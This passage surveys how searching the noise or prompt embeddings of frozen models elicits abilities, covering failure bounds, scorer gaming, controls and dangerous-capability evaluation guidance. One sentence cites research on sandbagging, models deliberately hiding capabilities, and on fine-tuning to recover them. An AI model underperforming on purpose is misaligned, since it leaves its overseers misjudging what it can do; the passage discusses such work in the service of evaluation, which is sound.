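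### Evolved prompt embeddings

A search can also add embeddings to the prompt that don't correspond to any word. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, use this in QD-LLM, which searches for a varied collection of good texts. For programming tasks, it sorts programs into 1,024 cells by features such as length and whether they use recursion, and keeps the best program in each cell:

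1. Start with eight vectors near the average embedding of programming keywords.
2. Choose the vectors saved in a filled cell and add Gaussian noise to them, sometimes after mixing them with another cell's vectors.
3. Put the new vectors before the task and let the frozen model write a program.
4. Save the program and its vectors if the cell is empty or if their median score over three evaluations beats the current one.

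QD-LLM evolves eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers in total, while the main model, Llama-3-70B, has 70 billion parameters. (Llama-3-70B's embeddings have 8,192 numbers each, a mismatch that the paper doesn't explain.) QD-LLM filled 41% of the cells, compared with 28% for an earlier method, QDAIF, and its combined score for quality and variety was 26.3, compared with 18.6. Without evolving the embeddings, QD-LLM scored 22.1, so evolution accounts for about half of its lead in that score. The results show that the frozen model can write more varied programs, but not that it can solve problems it would otherwise fail.

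The same approach is possible with an image model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 converts a prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in total. A search can mutate these vectors while holding the starting noise fixed, then generate and score an image as usual.

In such a model, the starting noise comes from a standard Gaussian, so a search can keep it typical. Prompt embeddings, which the text encoder produces only from text, have no such standard distribution, and a search can easily move to embeddings that no text would produce.

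*Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that a language model often produced chaotic text that never ended when training allowed unrestricted changes to its latent thoughts. The training also changed the model's weights, but searching over embeddings in a frozen model carries a similar risk because it can also give the model unfamiliar internal inputs. A scorer will reject obvious nonsense, but a good score doesn't show that the model would receive such an input in normal use.

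One version of QD-LLM avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, so they replaced each evolved vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. This version scored 27.2, compared with 21.4 for the best alternative. Because its final input is text that anyone could type, its results are better evidence of what the model can do in ordinary use.

Unrestricted prompt embeddings work more like a small set of new parameters. Prompt tuning, an established form of fine-tuning, trains the same kind of vectors with gradients and leaves the original weights frozen. QD-LLM finds them by evolution, but the result is still a set of learned numbers that has to accompany the model. For a noise vector, one can ask how often ordinary sampling would produce something similar. That question has no clear answer for an evolved prompt embedding, because ordinary use never draws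 one at random.

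## What a failed search shows

A noise search that finds no successful output may have missed an ability the generator has. How much the failure rules out depends on how the search chose its noise vectors, how many it tried and which successes the scorer could detect.

### The bound after N failures

Suppose a tester makes N attempts, each with new noise drawn in the ordinary way, and all of them fail. If the base success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the tester can exclude every p for which that chance is below 5%:

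(1 − p)ᴺ < 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −Np < −3, so the tester can exclude every rate for which

p > 3/N

After 300 failures, this excludes base success rates above 1%. After 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, or about one success in 3,300 attempts. Even a rate that low can matter for a widely used model, because a million attempts at 0.03% would produce about 300 successes.

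The calculation assumes that the scorer detects every success. If it misses half of them, the limit after 300 failures is 2% instead of 1%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts come from 60 noise vectors, with five random draws for each. If every vector either always succeeds or always fails, there are only 60 independent trials, and the limit is about 5%.

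A low base rate doesn't rule out an excellent noise vector. A rate of 0.5% could mean that every vector succeeds once in 200 attempts, or that one vector in 200 succeeds every time. In the second case, 300 random draws would miss all the good vectors 22% of the time. Patil and colleagues tried 5,000 vectors on the Square task without improvement, but even after that many, up to 0.06% of ordinary draws could still be clearly better.

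### Why adaptive searches have no such bound

In an adaptive search, the candidates in each round depend on earlier scores, so they aren't independent draws. The trust-region search described earlier spends a fifth of its budget on ordinary random noise. A failed run of 400 images would therefore include 80 random draws, enough to exclude base success rates above 3.7%. The other 320 candidates are altered copies of the best vectors so far, and the number of failures among them would be the same whether they surrounded the wanted output or never came near it.

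If the scores guide the search well, a failed search may be stronger evidence than 400 failed random draws. But nobody can calculate how much stronger without knowing how scores vary across the noise space. A tester who wants a bound can set aside part of the budget for independent draws and report the number of those draws separately.

### Causes of failure

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
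| The output lies outside the generator's support | Outputs never come close, whatever the method | Run a deterministic sampler backwards from a correct output and check whether the resulting noise is typical |
| The generator nearly ignores its noise | Different vectors give almost the same output | Compare the outputs of about 30 ordinary vectors before searching |
| The scorer gives the search nothing to climb | Every candidate gets the same score | Rescore the saved outputs with partial credit |
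| The good region is too small for the budget | The best score is still rising at the end | Increase the budget tenfold, or use gradients |
| The search settles early on one kind of output | Candidates become alike while the score stays flat | Restart from several independent vectors |
| The prompt blocks the ability | Outputs are competent but do the wrong task | Change the prompt and repeat a small search |

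**Support.** *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger intervention than choosing the noise, adding a learned push inside a frozen robot policy at every denoising step. The paper shows that this push multiplies the probability of each movement by a finite factor, so a movement with probability zero keeps probability zero. In practice, nearly every output has some noise vector that leads to it, so the test is whether that vector looks like an ordinary random draw. If it does, the output is probably within the support and the search failed for another reason. If it doesn't, a different correct output might still be within reach, so running the model backwards from one output isn't enough to show that the model can't succeed.

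**Insensitivity to noise.** In one simulated scene, the instruction was to pick up the butter at the front, but the policy picked up another object with all 32 noise seeds. By themselves, 32 failures rule out only success rates above about 9%. With the push at every step, the same frozen policy picked up the butter with 26 of the 32 seeds.

Gökmen and colleagues explain that the effect of the starting noise has to persist through every denoising step, while a change made near the end affects the movement almost directly. For the policy π₀.₅, they found that a unit change in the noise changed each number in the planned movement by only about 0.001 on average. The effect may be stronger than this average in a few directions, since Lee and colleagues raised the same policy's success rate on LIBERO just by removing the noise's average over time.

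Wagenmaker and colleagues expect policies trained on very narrow demonstrations to be insensitive to their input noise. Their method, DSRL, steered a Can policy trained for 9,000 rounds about as well as one trained for 3,000, although one might also expect longer training to narrow a policy's range.

**Uninformative scores.** If every candidate fails a pass-or-fail test, the scores give an adaptive search no way to rank them. Suppose 1% of noise vectors make a robot grasp an object, and 1% of those also make it put the object in the right place. A pass-or-fail search needs about 30,000 random draws for a 95% chance of one full success. With partial credit for grasping, about 300 draws should find a vector that produces a grasp. If half of the nearby vectors also produce a grasp, and 1% of those place the object correctly, about 600 more draws from nearby should be enough. Patil and colleagues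 note that saved attempts can be rescored for a different goal without running the robot again, which makes this cause easy to check.

**Random search can miss noise vectors that work.** In a two-dimensional example, Gökmen and colleagues trained a policy only on demonstrations of reaching the nearer of two objects, then told it to reach the farther one. Across 300 test cases, the best of 1,024 random noise vectors succeeded in 3.0%, while optimising the noise with a similar budget succeeded in 89.7%. So in most cases a working vector existed, but the random draws missed it. The theory in *LoRN* explains why a small part of the noise space can contain better vectors, but not how easily a search can find them.

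A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the ability is absent either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat curve in tests of language models can reflect a real limit or one that the test procedure imposes. A noise search may impose such a limit by steering every candidate towards the same region.

**Early convergence.** Patil and colleagues found that zero-order search failed with some random seeds, so a single run can be misleading. If 30% of starting points lead to success, one run fails 70% of the time, but five independent runs all fail only 17% of the time. Comparing the runs' outputs also helps, because five runs that end with the same wrong movement suggest a different problem from five that end with different wrong movements.

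Searching the noise for one prompt can miss an ability that appears readily with another. Pu and colleagues' video models, for example, showed more endings once the prompt named them. π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.4% of simulated tasks when Gökmen and colleagues reworded the instructions, but in only 26.0% when they changed the goal. The policy seems to repeat a movement that it associates with a familiar scene, even when the instruction calls for a different movement. In the two-dimensional example, too, the policy had reached objects at the required location in other training scenes.

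### Noise search, prompting and fine-tuning

Other ways of eliciting an ability can succeed where a noise search fails, but they may also supply part of the ability themselves.

| Method | What it can reach | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Noise search | Outputs that the frozen generator gives for the same prompt with different noise | Information from the scorer |
| Prompting | Abilities that other instructions or examples bring out | Facts, worked solutions or a plan |
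| Steering inside the network | Outputs too rare for a noise search to find | Information about the goal, such as an object's position |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that the network can recover or learn from training data | New skills |

Gökmen and colleagues compared noise optimisation with steering inside the network on 62 simulated tasks that π₀.₅ usually fails. The frozen policy succeeded in 4.6% of attempts with ordinary noise. Optimising the noise with 100 gradient steps raised this to 15.6%, and steering inside the network at every denoising step raised it to 19.9%. With 372 attempts per method, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Optimising the noise took 9.8 seconds per planned movement, while steering inside the network took 0.5 seconds. A search without gradients might have done worse than either method.

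Both methods used the target's position, which came from the simulator. In a larger test on the same tasks, a simple controller moved the gripper straight towards the target and let the policy take over once the gripper was within 8 cm. This combination succeeded in 16.7% of attempts, compared with 5.3% for the policy alone and 20.6% for the push. The target's position, together with the policy's existing ability to grasp, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the push's improvement.

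Steering can also hide an ability. In tests that changed only the objects' appearance, steering lowered π₀.₅'s success rate from 86.5% to 73.2%. A poor result after steering may therefore come from the steering, so testers should also keep the results of ordinary sampling.

The closest comparison with prompting comes from Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems, where worked examples in the prompt helped nearly as much as the search did. The examples may have taught the model how to approach the problems as well as eliciting what it could already do.

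Fine-tuning can go further because it changes the weights. Wagenmaker and colleagues compared DSRL with methods that train policies directly on the same recordings. On the two tasks where DSRL stayed at 0%, the best of these methods reached 27% and 16%. But on a task with two cubes, DSRL reached 53% and the best of the others 36%. The other methods could have learned new skills from the recordings, so the 27% and 16% results don't show that the frozen policies had hidden abilities.

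Fine-tuning does not always need fewer samples than searching the noise. On the robomimic tasks, DSRL needed at most a fifth as many samples as the methods it was compared with, including some that adapt the policy's weights. A short fine-tuning run that fails is therefore also weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Researchers who study deliberately hidden abilities, such as Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*), treat the results of tests that vary only the input as a lower bound on what a model can do. They find that fine-tuning can recover abilities that those tests miss.

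### Evaluators' guidance

Organisations that test language models for dangerous abilities have had to decide when a failure counts. In its guidelines on elicitation, the research organisation METR (2024) warns that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. It recommends at least basic fine-tuning, then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures, such as software bugs and refusals, have an easy fix that works across tasks. Testers should fix them or count the attempt as a success.
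- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. They count against the model if they remain after a serious effort on separate practice tasks.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps with some tasks but may cause problems with others.

The fixed noise vector that solved one LIBERO task every time and failed four others would be a trade-off under this classification. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not tested whether these categories behave as expected.

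In a related protocol, METR (2024) recommends that a tester who wants to show that a model is below some threshold track a confidence interval, repeat the tasks if the interval still includes the threshold, and correct for stopping early. Suppose a tester wants to show that a success rate is below 1%, and stops after 300 attempts if all fail. If there is one success, the tester continues to 473 attempts, where a total of one success would also put the 95% upper limit at 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the option to continue raises the chance of wrongly declaring it lower from 4.9% to 7.5%.

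The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how budget affects language-model agents in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Agents solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed one longer exercise with less than 30 million. If a score is still rising when a test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped increasing. Extra computation helped less on a healthcare benchmark, and AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work.

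A year earlier, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* listed generating several answers and choosing the best as one form of elicitation, alongside better prompts and access to tools. Under the protocol, researchers record negative results as well as positive ones. A useful record of a noise search would include the number of independent draws, the prompts and the scorer, so that others can calculate a bound and see what remains untested.

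Outside evaluators may also depend on information from the developer. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurance that its evaluators had not missed any elicitation techniques.

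## How a successful search can overstate the model

When a search finds a noise vector whose output scores well, the score may reflect what the generator can already do. But a high score can have other causes, and ruling them out takes different experiments. One such cause is luck in the scoring, which fresh draws correct for, as explained earlier. The others can mislead even when every score is exact.

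### Scores that rise faster than quality

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) searched the noise of the image model FLUX.1-dev with several scorers. For each of 200 prompts, the search kept whichever of about 96 random draws one scorer rated highest, and the other scorers then rated that image. A language model that can read images also rated each picture from 0 to 100 for qualities such as originality and accuracy to the prompt.

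| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The aesthetic score predicts how much people like the look of an image, regardless of the prompt, while CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. Searching with either score lowered the other. Compared with searching for the aesthetic score alone, searching with all three scores raised the aesthetic score less than half as much but raised the language model's rating more than twice as much. On prompts that name particular textures, choosing by aesthetic score lowered the score for correct textures from 0.629 to 0.583.

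Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" ("verifier" is their word for a scorer). The damage was small in these tests because every candidate was an ordinary sample from the model. Ma and colleagues point out that the search doesn't change the network, so the selected images stay within the range the model has learned to produce.

Gradient methods can push a score much further. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested DNO, one of the gradient methods described earlier, on 45 prompts that each asked for an animal. DNO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, while the best of 50 random draws reached 6.11. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred DNO's image to the unsearched one in 19 of the 45 pairs, and preferred the best-of-50 image to the unsearched one in 25. With so few pairs, neither result differs clearly from an even split, but DNO's much larger rise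 in score brought no detectable improvement in GPT-4o's preferences. For a prompt that asked for a fly, DNO produced a high-scoring image that didn't show one.

In a study with 100 volunteers, people also preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, even though MIRA's average aesthetic score was only 5.65. Zhai and colleagues developed MIRA, so they had an interest in the outcome. DNO adjusted the noise added during sampling as well as the starting noise, which gave it more freedom than an ordinary noise search.

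A scorer can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Jajal and colleagues searched for images that compress into small files. The best of 240 random draws averaged 66.9 kB, and PGPE, one of their evolutionary methods, got this down to 18.3 kB. The file sizes were correct, but the researchers saw that PGPE had consistently produced monochrome images without the details in the prompts.

Scorers trained on human preferences can also give high ratings to images that miss the main idea of the prompt. Schweiger and colleagues show examples for ImageReward and another preference model, HPSv2. The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes searches that overfit to a scorer's biases in a model that builds images piece by piece.

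### Judging with a different scorer

The control is to judge the chosen outputs with a scorer that the search did not use. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried different combinations of search scorer and final judge on images from the model Wan 2.1. When the same scorer guided the search and judged the result, the reported improvement over a single draw was 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. When general-purpose vision-language models chose the images, all three scores rose by between 6% and 14%.

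The 270% looks worse than it is because ImageReward scores are centred near zero, and a low starting score inflates percentage gains. A rise from 0.4 to 1.48, for example, would count as 270%. Comparisons within a single measure are safer, and they also show the largest gains when the search and the evaluation used the same scorer.

A second scorer helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the best of 100 images raises the score by about 3.5 on average, of which half, about 1.8, is real quality and half is error. A second scorer with unrelated errors would correctly measure a gain of 1.8, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first scorer's would measure 2.8. Two models trained on similar human ratings could easily have errors that correlated,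 so people or a physical test should also check a sample of the outputs.

Another useful check is to measure properties that the search did not optimize. In Schweiger and colleagues' molecule experiment, 88.3% of molecules were stable without a search, 84.2% after random search and 85.7% after their trust-region method, TRS. The black-box searches therefore reduced stability only slightly. But the experiment used the same prediction models to guide the search and to measure its success, so it is still unknown whether the molecules really have the requested properties.

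For proteins of 50 residues, TRS raised the designability score from 0.05 to 0.65. The average similarity between the successful designs and their nearest known structures also rose, from 0.70 to 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. These results are stronger evidence that the model can produce designable proteins than that it can invent new ones.

### When the scorer supplies the answer

A search also adds information. Picking one of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Taking the best of N independent draws can multiply the probability of any given kind of output by at most N. If an output occurs once in a billion ordinary draws, at most about one in a million searches of 1,024 draws will return it.

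Success in a random search is good evidence about the base success rate. If one of 1,024 independent draws succeeds, a tester can exclude base rates below about 0.005% at 95% confidence, because at any lower rate the chance of any success would be under 5%.

Adaptive searches can add far more information. If a search chooses 5 of 20 candidates in each round, there are 15,504 possible choices, so each round can add up to 13.9 bits. Fifty rounds can add up to about 696 bits, although the search scores only 1,000 outputs. The spectral search described earlier, SES, chose 5 of 10 candidates in each of 20 rounds, which allows about 160 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for picking the best of the same 200 images.

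These figures are upper limits. If luck decides which candidates score best, the choice carries no information about the goal. A coarse scorer also greatly reduces the information the choice can carry. Rawal and colleagues found that when a model rated images with whole numbers from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest score. If 32 of 1,024 outputs tie for first place and one of them is chosen at random, the choice carries at most 5 bits of information about the goal, rather than 10.

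A simple example shows how much a scorer can contribute. Suppose a program types 40 random characters, each equally likely to be any of the 26 letters or a space. The 40 random numbers that pick the characters are its input noise. The chance of typing one particular 40-character sentence is 1 in 27⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵⁷. Now suppose a scorer reports how many characters match the sentence:

1. Type any 40 characters and score them.
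2. Replace the first character with each of the other 26 in turn, and keep whichever gives the highest count.
3. Do the same at each of the remaining positions.

This finds the whole sentence after scoring at most 1 + 40 × 26 = 1,041 outputs. The best of 1,041 independent strings would usually have only six or seven correct characters. The program has no training and no information about the sentence, so all 190 bits needed to specify it came from the scorer.

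The noise the search selects is also typical, because every string is equally likely. So frozen weights and ordinary-looking noise don't guarantee that the generator already had the ability.

The extraction works because the scorer gives partial credit. If it accepted only the complete sentence, 1,041 attempts would almost certainly find nothing. Partial credit helps a search find rare abilities, but it also makes success weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. Scoring by distance from a known answer carries the most risk of overstating the model. Sellam and colleagues used such a score to recover a protein's helix, but their generator, unlike the typing program, had to produce a plausible protein at every step.

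### The same search on an untrained generator

Researchers can find out how much the scorer contributed by running the same search, with the same scorer and budget, on a generator that should lack the ability. This substitute could be the same network with random weights, an early version from its training, or a simple random program. If it does about as well, the original success is weak evidence that the trained model has the ability.

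Dodds, Bodin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation*. Their method, GenTuRBO, damages part of the best design found so far, rebuilds it with a frozen generator, and uses a statistical model to pick which rebuilt designs to score. It searches over designs rather than input noise, but the comparison tests the same point. The control replaced the generator with random changes and kept the same statistical model and selection rule. Each version scored 2,000 designs per run, including the starting designs, and the table gives averages over 20 runs.

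| Task and measure | With the trained generator | With random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein, medium difficulty, predicted fitness | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Fluorescent protein, hard, predicted fitness | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Virus shell protein, medium, predicted fitness | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Virus shell protein, hard, predicted fitness | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Sokoban puzzles, share of scored boards that were solvable | 88.8% | No new solvable boards |

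On three of the four protein tasks, random changes scored higher than the trained generator, so a high predicted fitness is not evidence that the generator contributed anything. The scores came from a neural network trained on laboratory data, and the experiment did not check whether the proposed proteins would work. Dodds and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect "high-scoring but unrealistic designs". Some of the designs may be good, but only laboratory tests could show which.

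The result was the opposite in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Random changes found no new solvable boards, so the generator's training was essential. This is the stronger of the two results, because a program can check exactly whether a board has a solution, which leaves no predictor errors for the search to exploit.

The substitute can be a simple program that guesses at random. In the maze experiments by Newman and colleagues, early screening of 66 noise vectors per maze solved 98.7% of the mazes on 4 × 4 grids. If the elf and the gift are in opposite corners of such a grid, there are only 20 shortest routes between them. Even if just one of these is safe, a program that picks among them at random has a 97% chance of finding it in 66 draws. With ten draws, the program's chance falls to 40%, but the video model solved 86.8% of the 4 × 4 mazes with ten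 videos. The ten-video result is therefore better evidence that the model does more than guess. The comparison is rough, because many of the mazes had shorter routes or several safe ones.

A 10 × 10 grid has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners. If only one is safe, 66 random picks would find it about 0.1% of the time. A success there would be much stronger evidence of the model's ability, but early screening solved none of those mazes.

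Running the same search on a network with random weights can be too easy a control to pass. An untrained image network may produce only static, so every output gets the same low score and the search cannot find a better one. Outscoring this network shows only that making pictures requires training. A model that makes equally good pictures but was trained without the relevant examples is a harder and more informative comparison.

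### A face generator that drew cats and cars

A search can also succeed by giving a network inputs it never receives in normal use. An early case involved StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of human faces. It converts 512 noise numbers into 512 style numbers and sends the same 512 style numbers to each of its 18 layers. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) gave each layer its own set, 9,216 numbers in all, and used gradients to adjust them until the output resembled a given photograph.

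The frozen network reproduced new faces and, at slightly lower quality, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. This depended on both the trained weights and the enlarged search space. Searching only the original 512 style numbers gave poor results, and so did searching the enlarged space of a network with random weights.

Abdal, Qin and Wonka concluded that the network had learned general-purpose filters. But when they blended two pictures that weren't faces, outlines of human faces appeared in the images in between. They conjectured that the early layers still produce a face-like structure and the later layers cover it.

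A search could use parts of the face generator to draw a cat, but the generator had no tendency to draw one. The search chose a separate set of style numbers for every layer, which ordinary generation doesn't do. It also needed the target photograph to score its results, so the scorer contained the answer.

Restricting the search to typical noise controls for this. Random search does so automatically because it draws every candidate from the model's usual noise distribution. Adaptive searches need one of the corrections described earlier or a penalty on unusual noise. For example, *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) keeps the prompt and weights fixed, adjusts the starting noise with gradients, and penalises noise that moves away from the Gaussian distribution.

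To check whether a vector is typical, a tester can compare it with 10,000 ordinary vectors on several measures, including those that most affect the output. For a robot policy, these include the noise's average over time. If the chosen vector has a normal length but a higher average than all 10,000 others, the result may not apply to normal use.

Keeping the noise typical doesn't make a scorer more reliable. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, DNO penalized unusual noise and still produced high-scoring images that ignored the prompt. They argue that limiting the noise can't be enough to prevent this, because small changes in noise can lead to very different images. Their proof uses a simple process that amplifies differences at every step, so it shows that small changes can have this effect, but not how often they do in real image models.

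### From one case to new ones

A noise vector found for one prompt shows at most that the generator can produce that output. If one vector works on many cases that the search never used, the generator has a disposition to do the task regularly under that noise.

Testing on cases the search did not use also limits how much the scorer can have contributed. Suppose each of 50 cases has two equally likely answers, and a search tries 1,024 noise vectors on a generator that can only guess. The chance that any vector gets all 50 right is at most 1,024/2⁵⁰, or about one in a trillion. A vector that did so would be strong evidence of ability even if the search had used all 50 cases.

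An adaptive search with room for 696 bits, by contrast, could store every answer, since 50 bits are enough for that. Only new cases can then separate ability from stored answers, because the scorer had no access to those cases and can't have passed on their answers.

A search can supply a general correction. If a robot tends to reach too high, the search may find noise that makes it aim lower everywhere. The correction then comes from the search, while the reaching and gripping come from the policy. This is still elicitation in a useful sense, because it takes far fewer bits to specify aiming lower than to specify how to pick up an object.

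The new cases should vary in every way the claim covers. New starting positions in the same small area support a claim about that area only. The banana search described earlier, for example, improved results at the searched location but not, overall, at four others. Likewise, a claim about an image model's ability to count objects needs tests with new objects and numbers, not just new random seeds for the same prompt.

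### Users with and without a checker

A search result reflects both the generator and the scorer, and most users don't have a scorer. Suppose a model produces a correct design once in 1,000 draws. Someone who asks for a few designs will probably get only bad ones, and without a scorer couldn't recognise a good one. The base success rate is the right measure of what the model offers that person.

Someone with a cheap automatic checker can use the same ability. If generating and checking a design costs one cent, finding a correct one costs $10 on average. If each check is a laboratory test that costs $500, the average rises to $500,000. The risk depends heavily on how easy it is to recognise success.

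Errors in the checker matter too. If it accepts every good design but also 1% of the bad ones, then out of 1,000 draws it accepts about one good design and ten bad ones. Only about 9% of the accepted designs are good, so the user needs a second, more reliable test.

A risk assessment needs both the base rate and the search result. The risk of accidents depends on the base rate and the number of uses, since a harmful output can do damage even if nobody was looking for it. The risk of deliberate misuse depends on what a capable person can find with a checker, and how much that costs. An assessment that reported only the base rate could make a model look safe when misuse would cost $10. The search result alone could make a rare output look like normal behaviour.

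The type of checker affects the second reading. A program that tests whether a lock opens can help someone who doesn't have the combination, but one that counts the correct digits is available only to someone who already has it. A search that succeeded only with a checker containing the answer adds little to the risk from people who lack the answer.

Only one person has to run the search. If the generator is deterministic, anyone given the noise vector can reproduce the output for the same prompt without a scorer. They can also reuse the vector on new cases if it works there. Both uses require control over the noise or its seed, which many services don't offer.

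Developers can run such searches defensively. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* tries to make image models forget a chosen concept. It searches for starting noise that brings the concept out strongly, then trains the model on those difficult cases.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented to show what a complete report of a noise search could contain. The model is a frozen robot policy that has to hang a mug on a hook in a simulator. The mug's starting position varies, and the policy normally draws fresh noise for every planned movement. The search sampled constant noise vectors at random.

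| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Base success rate with fresh noise | 63 of 300 attempts, 21% (95% interval 17% to 26%) |
| Search budget | 5,000 attempts |
| First round | 200 ordinary noise vectors, 20 attempts each |
| Second round | The best 10 vectors, 100 new attempts each |
| Chosen vector's scores in the search | 19 of 20, then 82 of 100 |
| Held-out test of the chosen vector | 228 of 300 new attempts, 76% (95% interval 71% to 81%) |
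| All-zero vector on the same starting positions | 75 of 300, 25% |
| Independent judges | People accepted 94 of 100 sampled successes and none of the 72 failures |
| Same search on an untrained network | 0 of 300 held-out attempts |
| Same search on an early training version | 45 of 300, up from 18 of 300 with fresh noise |
| Typical noise | Every candidate was an ordinary Gaussian draw |
| Most information the choice could add | 7.6 bits |
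| Hook at a new height | 33 of 100, compared with 19 of 100 with fresh noise |

The family size is 20 attempts in the first round and 100 in the second. The fall from 95% to 82% and then to 76% is the usual effect of selecting high scores, so only the last figure should be the main reported result. The test used the same 300 starting positions for the fresh noise and the chosen vector, and their results differed by 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 48 to 62.

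The independent judges rejected 6% of the sampled successes because the mug was leaning against the hook rather than hanging from it. This lowers the estimated success rate from 76% to about 71% (0.76 × 0.94).

The untrained network never succeeded, which puts its success rate below about 1%. The early version improved from 6% to 15%, so the search also helps a weaker policy but doesn't bring it close to the final one. The all-zero vector did little better than fresh noise, so removing the randomness can't explain the gain. Over both rounds, the search selected one vector from 200, so its choice can carry at most 7.6 bits, far too few to encode separate instructions for 300 new starting positions.

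At the new hook height, the gain was only 14 points (95% interval about 2 to 26), so the vector probably still helps there, but much less. A fair summary is therefore that, at the original height, the frozen policy can hang the mug in about 71% of attempts with its noise set to the chosen vector, compared with about 20% in ordinary use. The summary should also include what the search required, which was 5,000 simulated attempts and an automatic scorer, and that reusing the vector requires only control of the noise.
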